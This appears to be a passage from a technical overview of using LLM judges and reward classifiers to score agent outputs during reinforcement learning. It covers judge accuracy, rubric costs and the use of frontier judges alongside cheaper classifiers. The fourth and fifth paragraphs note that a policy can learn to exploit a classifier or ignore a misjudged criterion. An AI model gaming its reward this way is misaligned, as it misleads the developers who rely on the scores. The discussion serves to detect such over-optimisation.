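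The best judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro for research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 for coding, at 89.4%. These figures give equal weight to criteria the agent met and criteria it missed, so guessing scores 50%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as people. Other strong models were much weaker in some areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0% on coding overall but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use.

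Even a good judge makes many mistakes over a long rubric. If each verdict is right 89.4% of the time and the errors are independent, the judge gets all ten items of a rubric right only about a third of the time. The total score may still be close, since one wrong item changes it by only a tenth. Errors do more harm if they recur on the same criterion, because the policy can then learn to ignore that criterion.

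Rubrics also raise the cost. Checking ten criteria separately on a 49,000-token record means reading the record ten times, which costs about $1 at $2 per million input tokens. Peng and colleagues found that checking several criteria in one call saves money but lowers accuracy. A majority vote over repeated checks raises accuracy, though each extra vote adds less.

Many projects combine the two by having an expensive judge label data and training a cheaper evaluator on the labels. The Tulu classifiers learned from GPT-4o's labels, and the OS-Shepherd judges learned from those of frontier models. Sun and colleagues could discard the doubtful cases, about 15% of the records judged, when building the OS-Shepherd dataset, but during reinforcement learning every answer needs a score.

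Other projects use classifiers and judges side by side. The evaluators in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, include a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier, an older and weaker classifier, one trained for safety, and three sizes of GPT-5 as prompted judges. They are used to label preferences during training and to compare the resulting policies. A developer who trains with a cheap classifier can use a frontier judge to catch over-optimisation, since a policy that has learned to exploit the classifier won't necessarily get high scores from the judge.

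The Arena-Hard result shows the limits of that safeguard, because GPT-4.1 overrated a policy it had not helped train. Adding more judges may not help much. Sun and colleagues found that the strongest judges tend to err on the same records, and that a majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. On 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't reliably identify which one. Occasional checks by people, or by programs where the task allows, are a more independent test of whether a rising score means a better policy.
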